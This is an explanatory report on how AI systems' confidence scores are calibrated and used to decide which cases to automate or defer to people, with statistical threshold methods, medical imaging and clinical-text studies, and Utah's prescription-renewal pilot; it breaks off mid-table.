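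A probe is a small classifier that predicts whether an answer is right from the model's internal state, the numbers the model computes while producing the answer. The developer trains the probe on numbers recorded for many graded answers, and each score then takes one short calculation. The classifier that Alves and Vermeersch tested was a probe, and it ranked answers much less well on questions from unfamiliar sources. A probe may learn what mistakes look like in its training cases and miss mistakes that look different. It also has to be retrained for each new version of the model, because the same numbers may no longer mean the same thing.

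Zellinger and Thomson considered probes, repeated sampling and separately trained judges the best-performing individual sources of confidence scores. They chose token probabilities instead because they wanted a method that needed little data and didn't require access to the model's internals or repeated calls.

### Training that rewards accurate confidence

Developers can also train a model to state better numbers. In one form of reinforcement learning, the model answers a question, states a confidence c, and receives the reward

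R = z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99. A wrong answer earns −0.81 if the confidence was 0.9, but only −0.01 if it was 0.1. If the true chance of being right is p, the average penalty is p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c², which is smallest when c = p. The model therefore gets the most reward by stating its real chance of being right. The same kind of reward can apply to a whole agent task, with success at the task in place of a correct answer.

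In practice the reward has a weaker effect than the formula suggests. When Wang, Luo and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3-8B this way, its ECE fell but its AUROC didn't rise. Reinforcement learning can only reward numbers the model states, and this model rarely stated low ones. They prove that the pressure to use a value more or less often is limited by how often the model already uses it. Training therefore shifted the model among the few values it already used often until its stated confidence matched its average accuracy, but the model didn't learn to separate right answers from wrong ones.

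The paper's remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. The researchers drew 50 answers to each question and scored each answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong. An answer's target confidence is the average of its score and the question's success rate. If 30 of the 50 are right, the right ones get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3. The training set contains equal numbers of answers for each target value, so that the model learns to state low confidence as well as high. The model learns to state its confidence from all the answers, but learns its reasoning only from the correct ones.

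Across 16 test sets and five versions of the reward, this first stage improved calibration and discrimination and left accuracy about the same. The method requires questions whose answers a program can check, so it suits mathematics better than contract review.

### From a raw score to a probability

A confidence number between 0 and 1 is not necessarily a probability of success. *Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable* (Paul, 2026) tests a controller that picks one of 729 configurations of an agent for each task, combining choices such as prompt style, tool use and the number of steps allowed. The controller's scores for the configurations can be converted into probabilities that add up to 1, and Paul checked whether the probability of the chosen configuration could show when to escalate. That probability averaged 0.0014 over 240 tasks, while the agent succeeded on 64% of tasks with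 one version of the controller and 58% with another. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.607.

The scores were low because the controller had 729 configurations to choose from. If it has not yet learned to favor any of them, it gives each a probability of 1/729, or about 0.0014. The score is the probability the controller assigns to a configuration, but the operator needs the probability that the task will succeed. At any ordinary threshold, the system would escalate essentially every task. Paul suggests recalibrating the score, or replacing it with the gap between the estimated values of the two best configurations, but tested neither. Recalibration might only replace 0.0014 with about 0.61 on every task, unless the tiny differences between scores turn out to predict success.

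Recalibration uses graded past cases to learn how often each score goes with a correct answer. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw token scores by one constant before they become probabilities, which can pull extreme values back toward the middle. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve,

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·s + b)))

where s is the score and the graded cases determine a and b. Zellinger and Thomson found that the standard version works badly on token probabilities crowded near 1. They first replaced each probability p with log(1/(1 − p)), which turns 0.99, 0.999 and 0.9999 into 4.6, 6.9 and 9.2 and so spreads them out. With that change, 50 or 100 graded cases were enough for good calibration, and the ECE was half that of standard Platt scaling.

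As long as a is positive, the curve always rises, so the correction keeps the cases in the same order and leaves AUROC unchanged. Results from Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, illustrate the effect. They had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. The model stated a probability of success for each and then tried to solve them. The researchers excluded 13 entries that already had a solution or were badly stated. The model solved nine of the other 87, although its stated probabilities averaged 0.617, which implied about 54 successes. The ECE was 0.513 and the AUROC 0.714.

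Dividing every stated probability by six would bring the average close to the actual success rate and cut the ECE to about 0.06 on these same problems. The AUROC would still be 0.714. That figure is uncertain because there were only nine successes, and a standard approximation gives a 95% range of roughly 0.52 to 0.91.

The corrected scores would run from 0.08 to 0.15, so no threshold would select a set of problems the model can be relied on to solve. It solved only four of the 17 problems with a stated probability of at least 0.75. The ranking could still help someone decide where to use computing time, because the success rate among those 17 was 3.3 times the rate among the rest.

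A correction can improve the ranking only if it uses information that the score doesn't already contain. If graded cases show that a model is overconfident about contracts with handwritten amendments, the operator can lower the scores of those contracts alone, which changes their place in the ranking.

### How well do current models know their limits?

Research conjectures are an extreme test, and some commercial models have done much better on short questions. *ConfidenceBench* covers 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all of which now have successors. Its 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions cover spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

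Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. GPT-5 did better at its standard reasoning effort (0.117) than at low effort (0.141), but high effort did not improve the score further (0.121).

Five of the 15 models had Brier scores above 0.1875 (higher is worse), the expected score for guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% confidence. Some of the five may still be well calibrated, because a perfectly calibrated model that always states 70% has an expected score of 0.21. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score of 0.367 is clearer evidence of poor calibration, because a perfectly calibrated model's expected score can't exceed 0.25.

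Figures on how often a model guesses are more recent. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience, in which a model may decline to answer. The current version has 3,000 questions, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The firm reports how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, as a share of the questions it didn't answer correctly. It calls this the hallucination rate, though "guessing rate" describes it better.

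In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a guessing rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some models guess far less often, such as G9v3-3B at 12% and G9v3-39A5B at 13% in one list from Artificial Analysis.

The guessing rate measures willingness to abstain, not calibration, because its calculation uses no confidence score. A model that answered every question would have a guessing rate of 100% even if it attached exactly the right probability to each answer, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, has the lowest rate on the same list, at 1%.

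The guessing rate still matters to an operator who relies on the model to abstain by itself. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The first has a guessing rate of 51%, so it answers about 20 of the other 40 questions wrongly and abstains on the rest, which makes about 25% of its answers wrong. The second has a guessing rate of 12%, so it gives about five wrong answers, and fewer than 8% of its answers are wrong. Each model has one combination of coverage and selective risk, and the operator needs a confidence score and a threshold to choose a different combination.

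### Choosing a threshold on graded cases

To choose a threshold, the operator needs held-out cases, meaning graded cases that played no part in training the model or the scorer or in fitting the recalibration. The linear expectation constraint method, or LEC, from Wang, Aniri and colleagues, uses such cases to keep the error rate among accepted answers below a target α:

1. Run the system on the held-out cases and sort them from most to least confident.
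2. For each possible threshold, count the accepted cases, k, and the errors among them.
3. Keep the thresholds for which errors + 1 ≤ α × k.
4. Choose the lowest of these, which accepts the most cases. If no threshold passes, automate nothing.

The rule comes from restating the target error rate as a condition on an average score. An accepted error scores 1 − α, an accepted correct answer scores −α, and an escalated case scores 0. The error rate among accepted cases is at most α if the average score across all cases is zero or less. The extra 1 in the third step allows for the next, unseen case, which might be an error.

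The invoice company could apply the rule to its batch of 1,000 after grading the invoices and finding the 7 errors among the 700 easy ones and the 45 among the 300 hard ones.

| Threshold | Accepted | Errors + 1 | Limit at a 5% target | Limit at a 6% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 700 | 8 | 35 | 42 |
| 0.96 | 1,000 | 53 | 50 | 60 |

With a target of 5%, only the higher threshold passes, and the clerks get the 300 hard invoices. With a target of 6%, the lower threshold also passes, and the system accepts everything. The easy invoices keep the average error rate low enough for the hard ones to be accepted, even though the cost formula shows that each hard invoice is worth a clerk's review. A limit on the average error rate therefore can't replace comparing costs.

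In tests on eight open models, LEC's average error rate stayed within the target. With a target of 5% on a set of general-knowledge questions, the error rate for OpenChat-3.5 averaged 4.97% over 500 random divisions of the data. That is so close to the target that many individual divisions must have exceeded it. On trivia questions with the same target, LEC accepted 72% of the correct answers from Qwen2.5-14B, compared with 62% for a stricter method based on confidence intervals. LEC found no usable threshold for the older Vicuna-7B. By default, the researchers counted an open-ended answer as correct if a program found its wording similar enough to the reference answer. A guarantee based on such grades limits how often the program would mark an accepted answer wrong, which may differ from how often the answer is actually wrong, so a hospital or law firm would want experts to do the grading.

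The method also extends to a cascade, in which a second model takes the cases where the first has low confidence. The operator has to set the two models' thresholds together. When the researchers chose each one separately for the same target, the guarantee failed for the system as a whole, probably because the second model receives mostly hard cases. The gain can be small. With a target of 5%, Qwen2.5-3B alone accepted 20.3% of the general-knowledge questions, Llama-3.1-8B alone about 33.4%, and the two together 33.9%.

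The proof of LEC's guarantee has a gap because it treats the threshold as fixed, although the method chooses the threshold using the same graded cases. Suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time, its score is unrelated to correctness, and the target is 5%. The 20 highest-scoring cases contain no errors in 12% of samples (0.9²⁰), and in those samples LEC finds a threshold that passes. The new cases it accepts will still be wrong 10% of the time, twice the target. This is much less of a problem with an informative score and thousands of graded cases, as in the paper's experiments. A company with a few hundred cases should choose the threshold on one set and confirm it on another.

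### How many cases does the confirmation need?

Suppose the company has fixed its threshold and wants to show that fewer than 1% of accepted answers are wrong. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of seeing n accepted cases without an error would be 0.99ⁿ. For 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.99 = 298.07

The company therefore needs 299 accepted cases without a single error. If it finds errors, it needs more cases to support the same conclusion.

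| Errors found | Accepted cases needed to show under 5% | Accepted cases needed to show under 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

Only accepted cases count toward the test, so if the system accepts 40% of what it receives, the company has to collect about 750 cases to get 299 accepted ones. A target error rate of 0.1% would take 2,995 accepted cases without an error.

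The company must also fix the sample size in advance. If it keeps adding cases until the figures look good, the chance of passing a bad system rises above 5%. Trying many thresholds on the same cases has the same effect. The stricter method that Wang, Aniri and colleagues used for comparison does this by calculating a separate bound at every possible threshold and keeping the most permissive threshold that passes.

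LEC needs only 100 cases without an error to accept a threshold for a target error rate of 1%, because it is designed to keep the error rate on target on average over many possible samples. The 299-case test limits the chance of approving a threshold that is too permissive. A system with a true error rate of 2% would make no errors in 100 cases 13% of the time, but in 299 cases only 0.2% of the time. The stricter test is more appropriate for a clinic that will choose one threshold and use it for a year.

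### When the guarantee lapses

Both methods assume that the graded cases and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change the statistics. A contract team breaks this assumption when it grades last year's supply contracts and then applies the threshold to employment contracts.

A threshold chosen on easier problems may admit many more errors when the problems get harder. Wang, Luo and colleagues trained a Qwen3-8B model to give accurate confidence. The trained model was 39.1% less accurate on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. An operator who chose a threshold on the easier set might see only a small rise in escalations on the harder one, even though many more of the accepted answers were wrong.

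The threshold also needs retesting when the model is replaced, even if the new one is better overall. The guessing rate, for example, fell from 92% to 51% between GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra. Changes to the prompt, the documents supplied or the reasoning effort can also alter the scores.

Operators can look for such changes by having people grade a random sample of accepted cases. A company that accepts 10,000 cases a month could repeat the 299-case test every month by grading 3% of them. Operators can't use the escalated cases for this, because those all scored below the threshold.

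Even when nothing changes, the guarantee covers only the average error rate across accepted cases. Suppose a system accepts 10,000 contract clauses and makes 48 errors on 9,600 standard clauses (0.5%) and 40 errors on 400 handwritten amendments (10%). The overall error rate is 0.88%, which is within a 1% limit despite the much higher rate on amendments. *ConfidenceBench* found similar differences between types of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and questions about exact words from books, but slightly underconfident on questions that nobody could answer from memory or reasoning.

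The company could test the amendments separately and give them their own threshold. Amendments make up 4% of accepted clauses, so the company would need about 7,500 accepted clauses to get 299 amendments. Testing many groups brings back the problem of repeated tries. If ten groups each have an error rate of exactly 1%, the chance that at least one of them passes the 299-case test is about 40%. If a group is too small to test, the company can send every case in it to a person.

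## How well do confidence scores sort medical cases in tests?

Most medical evidence on confidence scores comes from retrospective tests, in which researchers run a model on past cases with known answers and calculate how many it could have handled at a chosen error rate. The scores usually rank answers better than chance, but in two 2026 tests on medical images, researchers found almost no way to use them to keep the error rate at or below 5%. Some designs send low-scoring cases to a person and others to another model, but few of the tests measure what happens next.

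### Questions about medical images

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and answers in text. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) examines how many of these answers a hospital could accept without review. It tests five general-purpose models that a hospital could run on its own computers, using three public question sets: SLAKE (X-rays, CT and MRI scans), GMAI-MMBench (multiple-choice questions from across medicine) and PATH-VQA (pathology slides). Answers below a confidence threshold would go to a human reviewer, but no reviewer took part in the study.

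The researchers compared nine confidence scores. Two came from token probabilities, and three came from further queries to the model, which judged its own answer, rated it from 0 to 100, or answered ten paraphrases of the question. The other four came from probes on the model's internal state, trained on questions about everyday photographs. Half of each question set served as the hospital's graded cases. The researchers tried 100 thresholds on those cases and chose the lowest one that would, with 95% probability, keep the error rate among new accepted answers below a limit.

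| | SLAKE | GMAI-MMBench | PATH-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of the five models | 60.9% | 47.2% | 39.5% |
| Best AUROC of any score, before medical training | 0.695 | 0.627 | 0.653 |
| Best coverage at 20% error, one threshold for all five models | 11.5% | 7.1% | 0% |
| The same, after retraining a probe on local cases | 37.6% | 9.3% | 11.4% |
| Best coverage at 20% error for any single model | 70.0% | 26.0% | 30.7% |

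No score was best on every test set and measure. A probe called BICR, which learns from the difference between the model's internal state with the real image and with a blank one, had the highest AUROC on SLAKE and GMAI-MMBench. But on SLAKE it allowed only 6.0% coverage, against 11.5% for the two token-probability scores. Another probe, InternalInspector, had an excellent ECE of 0.03 on SLAKE but allowed only 7.6% coverage. Coverage at a low error rate depends on whether the cases with the very highest scores are free of errors, while AUROC and ECE average over all cases. The ratings from 0 to 100 did badly on every measure, with an ECE between 0.30 and 0.47 and no usable threshold on any of the three sets.

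A single threshold for all five models is a harsh test, because their accuracy ranged from 31% to 72%. A hospital would normally run one model and set a threshold for it. Even so, with the best result in the table, the system would answer 700 of every 1,000 questions and get up to 140 of those wrong. At an error limit of 10%, the best coverage for a single model was 26.9%. At 5%, none of the 462 combinations the researchers tried had a usable threshold. The statistical test explains some of these failures, since at a 5% limit it requires well over 100 accepted answers with no errors, and SLAKE had only about 1,000 graded questions. But results were no better on GMAI-MMBench, which had ten times as many.

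Looser ways of choosing a threshold often let the error rate exceed the 20% limit. When the researchers chose the lowest threshold with at most 20% errors on the graded cases, and left no margin for chance, the error rate on new cases exceeded 20% in 409 of 778 trials, compared with 1 of 210 with the margin. A fixed threshold of 0.8, which requires no graded cases, led to error rates above the limit in 12 of the 28 combinations where it accepted anything.

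The hospital also has to decide how to divide its graded cases between retraining the probe and setting the threshold. With 1,000 SLAKE questions, using half to retrain the BICR probe and half to set the threshold raised coverage across the five models from 6.8% to 37.6%. With only 500 questions, the same split lowered coverage for Qwen3-VL-8B, whose scores were already good, from 48.7% when all 500 were used to set the threshold to 5.1%.

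Such a score depends partly on information that has little to do with the patient's image. A simple classifier given only the question's wording and category ranked right answers above wrong ones better than the original BICR probe did on all three sets (0.786 against 0.695 on SLAKE), because it had learned which kinds of questions the models tend to get right. The retrained probe added information beyond that and allowed almost three times the coverage on SLAKE. The researchers also replaced images with unrelated photographs. When an answer stayed the same, the model had probably ignored the image. These answers were less accurate, but none of the trained probes gave them lower confidence. *Answer, Clarify, or Abstain* reports a related weakness in four medical vision-language models, which gave confident wrong answers when the image was corrupted or didn't match the text.

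Larger models and different prompts don't seem to fix the overconfidence. Byun (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, found it in three model families with between 2 and 38 billion parameters, and recommends recalibration as standard practice. According to Khanmohammadi and colleagues, ordinary recalibration in that study improved calibration but not discrimination, while a version that added a signal for hallucinated image content improved both. Tang and Chen (2026), in *OmniMed-Jev*, had a model assign a probability to each possible diagnosis or finding instead of writing its answer as text. Its calibration error was up to ten times lower than that of the text-writing version, at similar accuracy, but it was also trained with more detailed labels, so the gain may not come from the output format alone. Tang and Chen don't regard the result as evidence that the model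 is ready for clinical use.

### Brain scans of patients and of healthy people

*Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's stated confidence can decide which brain scans a clinician should read. Eight open-weight models classified 3,888 single MRI slices by whether they showed a tumour or gross abnormality, and gave a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each. Of these slices, 1,206 came from 150 patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, and 2,682 came from 100 healthy volunteers. About 70% of the patients' slices showed a tumour or a change caused by treatment.

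The models performed poorly, and their stated confidence didn't reflect it. Their balanced accuracy on the patients' slices (the average of the shares of abnormal and normal slices they got right) ranged from 0.51 to 0.66, where 0.50 is chance. Their average stated confidence ranged from 0.67 to 0.96. The most accurate model, Qwen3.6-27B, was right on 66% of the patients' slices but stated a confidence of about 0.95. Confidence also hardly changed with lesion size. Qwen3.6-27B detected nearly twice the share of the largest lesions as of the smallest, but its average confidence rose only from 0.95 to 0.96.

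The researchers then looked for the confidence threshold that gave the highest coverage at each error limit: 5%, 10% and 20%. They chose the thresholds after seeing the outcomes, so coverage figures above zero are optimistic, and a zero is strong evidence that no threshold would work. On the patients' slices, no threshold met the 5% limit for any model. The table shows results at the 10% and 20% limits for four of the eight models, and compares them with a rule that ignores confidence and accepts every "yes", every "no" or all answers.

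| Model | Share of abnormal slices detected | Coverage at 10% error | Coverage at 20% error | Coverage at 20% error, ignoring confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 62% | 24.4% | 48.3% | 51.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 69% | 0% | 57.8% | 0% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 64% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0% |
| MedGemma-4B | 42% | 0% | 0% | 35.2% |

For Gemma-4-12B and MedGemma-4B, accepting every "yes" covered more slices than using any confidence threshold. Confidence helped Qwen3.6-27B at the 20% error limit, but mainly because 20.2% of its "yes" answers were wrong, so removing a few was enough to meet the limit.

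The results depended heavily on who was scanned. On the healthy volunteers, InternVL2.5-8B met the 5% limit without deferring anything, because the reference answer was always "no" and the model rarely answers "yes". The same model missed 58% of the abnormal slices from patients. A hospital that tested its system only on healthy brains could approve a model that often misses tumours.

Sabbaghziarani and colleagues explain the change by splitting the covariance between confidence c and correctness z, which is positive when right answers tend to have higher confidence:

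Cov(c, z) = q(1 − q) × (μ_yes − μ_no) × (PPV − NPV) + differences within each answer

Here q is the share of "yes" answers, μ_yes and μ_no are the model's average confidence in its "yes" and "no" answers, and PPV and NPV are the shares of "yes" and "no" answers that are right. The first term depends on which answer the model gives more confidently and which is more often right in the population tested. Only the rest reflects whether, for the same answer, the model is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.

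Gemma-4-12B's average confidence depended almost entirely on whether it answered "yes" or "no", and hardly at all on whether the answer was right. It averaged 0.969 for correct "yes" answers, 0.970 for wrong ones, and 0.905 for both correct and wrong "no" answers. If every answer had exactly the average confidence for its type, a hospital system with a threshold of 0.95 would accept all the "yes" answers and defer all the "no" answers. The accepted answers would be right 83% of the time for the glioma patients and never for the healthy volunteers. For all eight models, the correlation between confidence and correctness had opposite signs in the two groups, although it was close to zero for two of the models.

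The skull had been digitally removed from the patients' images but not from the volunteers', so the images themselves may account for some of the difference. To isolate the effect of case mix, the researchers reweighted the patients' slices, keeping the model and its confidence the same. At the original mix, 1,000 slices would include 700 abnormal ones. Gemma-4-12B would answer "yes" for 431 of those and for 89 of the 300 normal ones, so 17% of its "yes" answers would be wrong. If only 100 of the 1,000 slices were abnormal, it would answer "yes" for 62 of them and for 268 of the 900 normal ones, so 81% of its "yes" answers would be wrong.

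The reference labels are also imperfect, because experts outlined the lesions using several types of scan, and a lesion may be invisible on the one slice that the model saw. The researchers therefore repeated the threshold search with four models, using only large lesions and normal slices far from any outlined area. Again, no threshold met the 5% limit.

### How a good average hides a bad result for one condition

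The same problem can arise within a single group of patients when a model predicts many conditions at once. In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) studied conventional neural networks, not language models, that use chest X-rays and measurements from the patient's record to predict which of 25 conditions an intensive-care patient has. Uncertain predictions would go to a clinician.

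MedFuse, the network that combined both sources, looked good on average. Its AUROC, the probability that a patient with a condition scores higher than one without it, was 0.739, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.02. Performance should have improved when the researchers removed the predictions it was least certain about, but the AUROC averaged over different levels of deferral was lower, at 0.705, and was close to chance for some conditions.

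This can happen with a rare condition. Suppose 6% of patients have it and the model gives every patient a probability of 6%. The model always answers "absent" with a confidence of 0.94, and it is right 94% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. But with a threshold of 0.90, the system accepts every answer and misses every patient who has the condition. Averaging the results over 25 conditions makes the failure even harder to see.

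One real condition in the study, "other upper respiratory disease", came close to this pattern. MedFuse had an ECE of only 0.007 for it, but the gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.92 among patients who had the disease. Across all 25 conditions, that gap averaged 0.49 for patients who had the condition and 0.09 for those who didn't. Deferral tended to help less, or to make results worse, for conditions with a larger gap among affected patients.

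Lechuga López and colleagues attribute the failure to miscalibration for the rarer outcome. That may not be the whole cause, because their measure groups patients by their true diagnosis, which nobody knows when the model makes its prediction. In the hypothetical example, the model is perfectly calibrated, but the gap for affected patients is still 0.94 because the model lacks discrimination, the ability to separate affected patients from unaffected ones.

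The attempted remedies also show that average ECE can be misleading. Temperature scaling slightly improved MedFuse's ECE but did not change its AUROC under deferral. Training with more weight on rare conditions raised that AUROC from 0.705 to 0.764 but more than doubled the ECE, to 0.05. A hospital that chose by average ECE would have rejected the more useful version. However, the AUROC gain is uncertain, because the improvements across three network designs were small and seldom statistically significant.

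### Clinical text: passing the case to a person or to another model

Tests on written records have produced better results, partly because the tasks are easier. In *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, Strong, Men and Noble (2025) used a 13-billion-parameter language model to read radiologists' reports on MRI scans of the lower back. For each of six levels of the spine, the model decided whether the report described any of three kinds of narrowing. The system sends uncertain cases to a person, with the model's best reason for and best reason against a diagnosis.

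The researchers compared the model's stated probability, a probe on its internal state, and the average of the two. They measured accuracy on the cases the model kept, averaged over every possible share of cases deferred.

| Score | Average accuracy on the cases kept | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 98.8% | 0.27 |
| Probe | 99.7% | 0.01 |
| Average of the two | 99.7% | 0.14 |

The probe was the best signal for choosing what to defer, while the average of the two gave slightly better diagnoses. These accuracies are less impressive than they look because about 95% of the correct answers were "absent", so a program that always gave that answer would score about 95%. The imbalance also makes the ECE look better, since nearly all the cases fall into the bin with the lowest probability of disease. When Strong and colleagues gave more weight to the sparsely filled bins, the probe's calibration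 error rose from 0.01 to 0.08.

This is one of the few tests in which people handled the deferred cases. Twenty researchers with biomedical backgrounds, none of them spine specialists, judged the 30 cases about which the model was least certain. Participants whose answer differed from the model's saw its reasoning and could change their answer. Every participant became more accurate, and with this guidance they did better on average than the model or unaided participants. They were also more likely to change their answer when the model was right. Participants who made the same error as the model moved on without seeing any guidance, so the design didn't test shared mistakes.

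In other systems, which are cascades, the deferred case goes to another model rather than a person. In *L2D-Clinical*, Kondadadi and Ortega (2026) trained a small program to decide when a specialised text classifier should pass a case to GPT-5-nano. The program uses the classifier's uncertainty and features of the text, such as its length and whether it contains phrases like "caused by". They report F1, which combines the share of true cases found with the share of reported cases that are true.

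| | Drug side effects in 500 sentences | Treatment outcomes in 279 cases |
|---|---|---|
| F1, specialised classifier alone | 0.911 | 0.887 |
| F1, GPT-5-nano alone | 0.765 | 0.967 |
| F1, fixed confidence threshold (share deferred) | 0.921 (2.2%) | 0.971 (26.2%) |
| F1, learned deferral (share deferred) | 0.928 (7.0%) | 0.980 (16.8%) |

On the side-effect task, deferral helped even though GPT-5-nano was much weaker overall than the classifier. GPT-5-nano found 95% of the side effects, against the classifier's 88%, so it could correct some of the classifier's omissions. But learned deferral was only slightly more accurate than a plain threshold. The reported accuracies, 95.8% and 95.4%, differ by two sentences out of 500, and the paper gives no confidence intervals.

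The treatment-outcome test also excluded many of the hard cases. GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 supplied the reference labels, and the researchers dropped the 16% of cases on which the two models disagreed. A deferral system would probably matter most in those cases.

A cascade also can't correct an error that both models make. Kondadadi and Ortega examined 36 remaining errors on the side-effect task (more than the 21 that their accuracy figure implies) and found that both models were wrong in 19. In another 11, the system replaced a correct answer from the classifier with a wrong one from GPT-5-nano. The deferral program estimates only whether the classifier is wrong. Mozannar and Sontag's rule would also take into account how likely GPT-5-nano is to be right.

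*ConfTriage* (Islam, Abdaljalil and colleagues, 2026) describes another cascade, which decides whether a lung nodule is malignant. A language model reads a description of the nodule and states its confidence, which the system recalibrates by Platt scaling. The system settled 76.5% of cases this way and passed the rest to a specialised image model, for a combined F1 of 0.88. However, the descriptions came from expert readers' ratings of each nodule's shape, margin and texture, so someone still had to look at the scan. The hospital would also still have to train the image model for the remaining cases.

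### When the answer format creates the error

Every figure so far depends on judging each answer right or wrong. In triage, where a model says how urgently a patient needs care, that judgement can change with the format of the question. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) examined a benchmark from the same year by Ramaswamy and colleagues, who reported that a model recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies. The model had to choose one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department).

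Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave three smaller open models 60 of these cases in two versions. Both versions described the patient identically, but one required the model to answer with a letter and the other let it answer freely.

| | Correct with a letter | Correct in free text | Too little urgency, letter | Too little urgency, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.0% | 71.7% | 20 cases | 5 cases |
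| Gemma 3 12B | 81.7% | 71.7% | 4 cases | 8 cases |

For the smaller model, three quarters of the apparent failures to recognise urgency disappeared when it could answer in its own words. Its usual mistake was to choose "see a doctor in the next few weeks" when the right answer was "within 24 to 48 hours". Reordering the letters assigned to the options raised its accuracy to 69.8%, almost the free-text figure, so much of the gap came from the layout of the options. The larger model, by contrast, did worse in free text. The third model, Qwen3-8B, did too, but its difference could easily be chance.

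Some larger models show the effect too. Fraile Navarro and colleagues cite an earlier study of an asthma emergency in which GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models gave the right advice in 0% to 24% of trials when they had to choose a letter and in 100% when they could write freely. Two Claude models did no worse when they had to choose a letter. A confidence score tested on the forced answers would be marked down for missing errors that the models might not make in ordinary use.

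A forced choice also doesn't allow a sensible deferral. In four free-text answers, Gemma 3 12B made its advice depend on a missing fact. One of them told a patient with symptoms of high blood pressure to go to the emergency department if the reading was above 180/120, see a doctor within a day if it was above 140, and wait a week or two if it was lower. Two language models graded the answers. When limited to the four letters, they assigned all four of these answers to "see a doctor in the next few weeks". When they could also mark an answer as deferred, Gemma's measured accuracy fell from 71.7% to about 66%, because no deferral counted as correct.

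Whether a deferral is proper is a clinical judgement, and clinicians may disagree with the graders. One clinician, a co-author of the study who didn't know the graders' labels, reviewed 16 answers and judged three of the four deferrals appropriate. The clinician mostly agreed with the graders but differed on two cases. In one, the model and both graders chose monitoring at home, which matched the reference answer. The clinician thought it was too early to commit, because only time would show whether the symptoms would subside. In the other, an emergency, the graders read the answer as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The clinician read it as a deferral, and an improper one, because the patient needed urgent care. Accepting only the reference answer would therefore penalise the caution this clinician wanted in the first case, while giving credit for every deferral would reward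 the hesitation the clinician saw in the second.

Such disagreements matter most when the error limit is strict. Khanmohammadi and colleagues used a language model to grade answers, and a human annotator with no medical training disagreed with its grades on 3.5% of a sample of free-form answers. If the rate were similar among accepted answers, disputed grades alone would take up most of a 5% error limit.

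### Case mix, reviewers and patients

None of these tests used the mix of cases a working clinic receives. An emergency visit was an acceptable answer for 28 of the 60 triage cases, and 70% of the glioma patients' slices were abnormal because of how the researchers sampled them. SLAKE asks about 12 questions per image, so its main coverage figures apply to new questions about images already in the graded cases. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues calculated coverage for unseen images, it fell from 6.8% to zero with the original BICR probe and from 37.6% to 30.6% with the retrained probe. Evidence on the real mix of cases has to come from live use, such as Utah's pilot scheme for renewing prescriptions.

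Most of the tests also don't measure what happens after a case is deferred. With Gemma-4-12B and a 10% error limit, the system would accept 294 of the 1,206 patient slices, with up to 29 errors, and send the other 912 to a clinician. If the clinician were wrong on 5% of those, that would add about 46 errors, more than the system's own. The true figure could be higher or lower, since nobody measured how well clinicians read the deferred slices. Tang and Chen cite work by Jabbour and colleagues as evidence that deferral can move errors elsewhere without removing them. An experiment has also tested how a model's abstention affects clinicians' decisions.

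The tests count errors without measuring how much they harm patients. Selective risk gives a missed tumour the same weight as a false alarm that a second scan would correct. Khanmohammadi and colleagues weighted errors by severity, but a language model drafted the severity levels and no clinician validated them. No test followed patients to find out whether accepted errors delayed their treatment, or whether sending cases to a doctor made patients wait longer.

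## What has happened where a medical system decides in live use which cases need a doctor?

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system run by the company Doctronic handles requests to renew prescriptions. The state agreed not to enforce certain rules that reserve prescribing for licensed professionals. The system decides which renewals to recommend and which requests need a doctor's judgement, so it sorts cases as the systems in retrospective tests do, but for real patients. The published results come from a stage in which a doctor checked every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. The pilot's public documents also don't describe a confidence score, so we can learn little about such scores from the results.

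### What sends a request to a doctor

Schedule B of Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, signed in October 2025, describes how the system renews prescriptions. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national network of prescription records, then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent changes in health. If clinical guidelines support a renewal, the system can order a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

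The agreement provides several routes to a doctor:

| What triggers escalation | How the trigger works |
|---|---|
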